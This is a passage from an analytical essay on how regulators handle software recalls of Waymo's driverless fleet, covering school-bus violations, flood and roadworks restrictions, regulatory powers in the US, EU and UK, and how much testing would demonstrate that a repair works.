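In an ordinary recall, the maker writes to owners and asks them to bring their cars in for repair. Many never do, so the regulator tracks how many cars the maker has repaired. Waymo owns its whole fleet and had updated every affected car 15 days before it decided on the recall, so it had no other owners to notify and no updates left to install. An earlier recall, over collisions with gates and chains, also covered software that Waymo had already replaced in November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

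Such a recall puts the fault, its cause and the claimed remedy on the public record, so NHTSA can hold the company to that claim if the behaviour returns. Waymo wants further talks on how recall procedures should apply to software that companies keep updating, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. A different word might be clearer, since passengers may think a recalled car has gone back to a workshop, but the case for dropping the filing is weak.

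After a recall, a company normally files eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. These track the share of cars repaired, which is 100% from the first report onwards if a fleet installs the repair on every car within days. It would be more useful to report how often the fault has recurred, and in how many encounters with the conditions that trigger it.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of how safe a company is. A company that looks hard for faults and files a recall for each will have more recalls than one that repairs its software without filing any.

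### The violations after the repair

The Austin district said Waymo received a 20th citation after reporting that the fault was fixed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

Some violations may also have happened before the faulty release. By December, Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the earliest was in May, the August release can't have caused it.

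The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary account of one case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

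The November repair stopped the cars from giving priority vehicles precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. Even if it worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this violation, because the car acted on a human assistant's wrong answer. A better safeguard would keep the car stopped for as long as it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's argument that people do this often. But Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one software change, which the district can't do for human drivers.

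On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the repair, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Its notice lists eight citations from Austin but withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny based on the filing.

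The repair may have reduced the danger without removing it, even though most of the incidents came afterwards. The faulty release was on the road for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period after that may have been much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, for example, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly average fell from ten to three.

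Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The Austin district's count of violations rose by five between late November and mid-January. At that pace, the district would have recorded well over ten more in the school months from March to early November. Recording none would be good evidence of a real improvement, provided that the district was still checking its bus cameras and Waymo's cars were still meeting its buses as often.

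A violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it and somebody acts on the evidence. The first violation that Waymo traced to the faulty release brought no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA should therefore ask Waymo for its records of every violation since March.

### How many school buses would prove the repair?

Suppose NHTSA wants 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. By the calculation used for crash-free miles, it would need data on about 3,000 encounters with no violations, or about 4,700 with one.

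Ordinary service is the best source of encounters. A fleet that meets 10,000 stopped school buses a quarter, as in the previous section's invented example, would have 3,000 encounters in about four weeks of term. The company could find these in its logs, except any in which its software failed to recognise the bus. Cameras on the buses provide an independent check. An investigator could sample the stops recorded on the district's video, look for Waymo cars, and see whether the company's list includes those encounters.

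Testers can also stage encounters. Waymo tested its software with the Austin district's buses in December 2025, according to Ekbatani. If each run takes three minutes, 3,000 runs take 150 hours, or 30 hours with five cars. Staging lets testers repeat difficult cases, such as the approach from a side street in Atlanta. But 3,000 runs past one bus in an empty car park would mostly repeat the same test, so they would be weaker evidence than 3,000 encounters on the road.

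Engineers can also replay recorded encounters in a simulator and vary the light, the traffic and the angle of the bus. These runs help find faults, but an investigator shouldn't add them to the 3,000 unless the company has shown that simulated cars make the same mistakes as real ones. The runs should also include a remote assistant who sometimes gives wrong answers, because a simulator that always supplies the right answer could not have reproduced the violation of 12 January.

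A target of one violation in 1,000 encounters is lenient, because with 10,000 encounters a quarter it would allow up to ten violations. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or about nine months of term time. But a fleet with a true rate of one in 2,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a violation. One violation during the count should therefore prompt an investigation of that case, not an automatic finding that the repair failed.

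### Keeping the cars out of floods

Waymo can also deal with a defect by restricting where its cars go. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It then recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, using those limits as an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

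NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. Waymo had made the fleet safer within hours, but the cars still could not be relied on to stop at deep water.

A restriction is quick to apply and easy to check. An investigator can compare the cars' positions with weather records to see whether any were on a restricted road during a storm. But the restriction depends on accurate forecasts and maps, and a blocked drain can flood a road that nobody marked. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Pausing a whole city's service is the safest restriction and the most expensive, so the company will want to lift it soon. The regulator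 and the company should agree in advance on what evidence would justify lifting it.

### Three attempts to keep cars out of roadworks

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better aware of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

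Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more closed-lane incidents occurred from 1 October to 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet over the closed-lane problem and taken them off freeways while it works on a final remedy. A second recall, issued the same day, covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already repaired.

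Each repair dealt with the causes the company had just found, but the cars kept entering closed lanes for other reasons. A regulator can guard against this by defining the defect as what the car does. In its December letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked about any case in which a car passed a school bus that was loading or unloading, whatever the reason. Waymo's recall covered only a fault present in the software between two release dates. Under the narrower definition, a company can truthfully report a complete repair while its cars still endanger children by passing school buses for other reasons.

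### Who can take the cars off the road?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded much faster to the freeway incidents than NHTSA did to the school bus incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state, for service or testing, until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

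The DMV's April 2026 rules let it limit a fleet's area, speed or size, or the weather it drives in, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Police notices of noncompliance give the department evidence for imposing these limits. A regulator whose only serious sanction is to suspend a permit, as the DMV did with Cruise, may hesitate to use it over a fault that affects one kind of road. A narrow limit is easier to justify and lets the company keep operating on city streets.

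California also puts the burden of proof on the company. Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars are fit to return to freeways, whereas NHTSA has to gather evidence of a defect while the cars keep driving. NHTSA can ask a court to intervene, but it could not on its own authority order Waymo to stay off Austin's streets at school times. The DMV's order applies only in California, and Waymo itself decided to withdraw from freeways elsewhere.

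In type-approval countries, the authority that approved a vehicle can withdraw the approval if the vehicle no longer conforms. Under the 1958 UN agreement, a country that finds a fault in a vehicle approved elsewhere must raise it with the authority that granted the approval, but can restrict dangerous vehicles on its own roads in the meantime. Withdrawal mainly prevents the company from selling or registering more vehicles of that type, so the authority also needs a power to restrict or recall those already carrying passengers.

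In the EU, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 lets national authorities test vehicles already in use and require companies to correct, restrict or recall them. The European Commission can also take EU-wide measures and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. For a fleet as large as the one in the school-bus recall, the maximum fine would be about €92 million.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government more options. It can order a company to correct a fault or put right the harm it caused, impose a fine, or change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to establish blame or liability. The NTSB works in a similar way. Keeping investigation separate from blame can produce better evidence. The remote assistant in Michigan, for instance, may explain more freely what the video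 showed if they can't lose their job over the answer. But neither kind of investigator can order a repair, so their findings lead to one only if the regulator or the company acts on them.

### When an update needs a new approval

US companies don't need federal approval for a software update, so no federal official had to examine the August 2025 release before it reached Waymo's fleet. California requires a company to get permission before it extends its operational design domain (ODD), but generally not before it releases new software for use within that domain.

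UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates in countries that use type approval. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates and must determine whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. Inspectors can use an identification number to check which approved software a vehicle is running.

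The weak point is the company's judgement of what an update affects. The August release changed how the cars predict other road users. That description doesn't mention school buses, so engineers could in good faith have classed the release as an improvement to prediction that needed no review. A safer rule would require the company to run each new version through a fixed set of safety scenarios and notify the authority if the car behaved materially differently in any of them, whatever the engineers had meant to change. Extending the ODD, replacing a sensor or altering the fallback should always require a review.

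Urgent repairs need a faster route, so the authority could let a company install one at once and review it afterwards, as long as the company can also switch the repair off. Waymo began installing its school-bus repair six days after deciding to release it. If an authority had first taken 60 days to review it, and citations had continued at the earlier pace of 12 in about seven weeks, Waymo would have received roughly 14 more.

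### What regression testing should show

Regression testing means rerunning old tests to check that an update hasn't broken anything. If an update makes cars pass 2% of stopped school buses, engineers need 149 varied school-bus runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Average scores can hide new faults. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 10,000 scenarios, and the new one fixes 40 of those but fails five that the old one passed. Total failures drop from 60 to 25, but an assessor should still ask to see the five new failures first, because they may come from an unintended interaction, like the one between Waymo's predictions and its rule about priority vehicles.

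The tests should also cover situations similar to the one the repair addresses. A car that has learned to stay stopped for a school bus might also stay stopped in front of an ambulance, or wait indefinitely behind an empty bus with a broken stop arm. Tests of the school-bus repair should therefore include a bus with an ambulance approaching from behind, a bus that has just retracted its arm, and a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer.

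Finally, the company can release the update to part of the fleet and compare the two groups of cars. Suppose each group encounters 500 stopped school buses, and the cars with the old software commit ten violations while the updated cars commit none. If the update made no difference, all ten violations would fall in the old group only about once in 1,000 such trials. The comparison is fair only if both groups drive in the same places at the same hours, so the company should choose at random which cars get the update first. Waymo installed its school-bus repair in stages over 12 days while schools were in session, so its logs may already contain the data for such a comparison, and NHTSA could ask for it.
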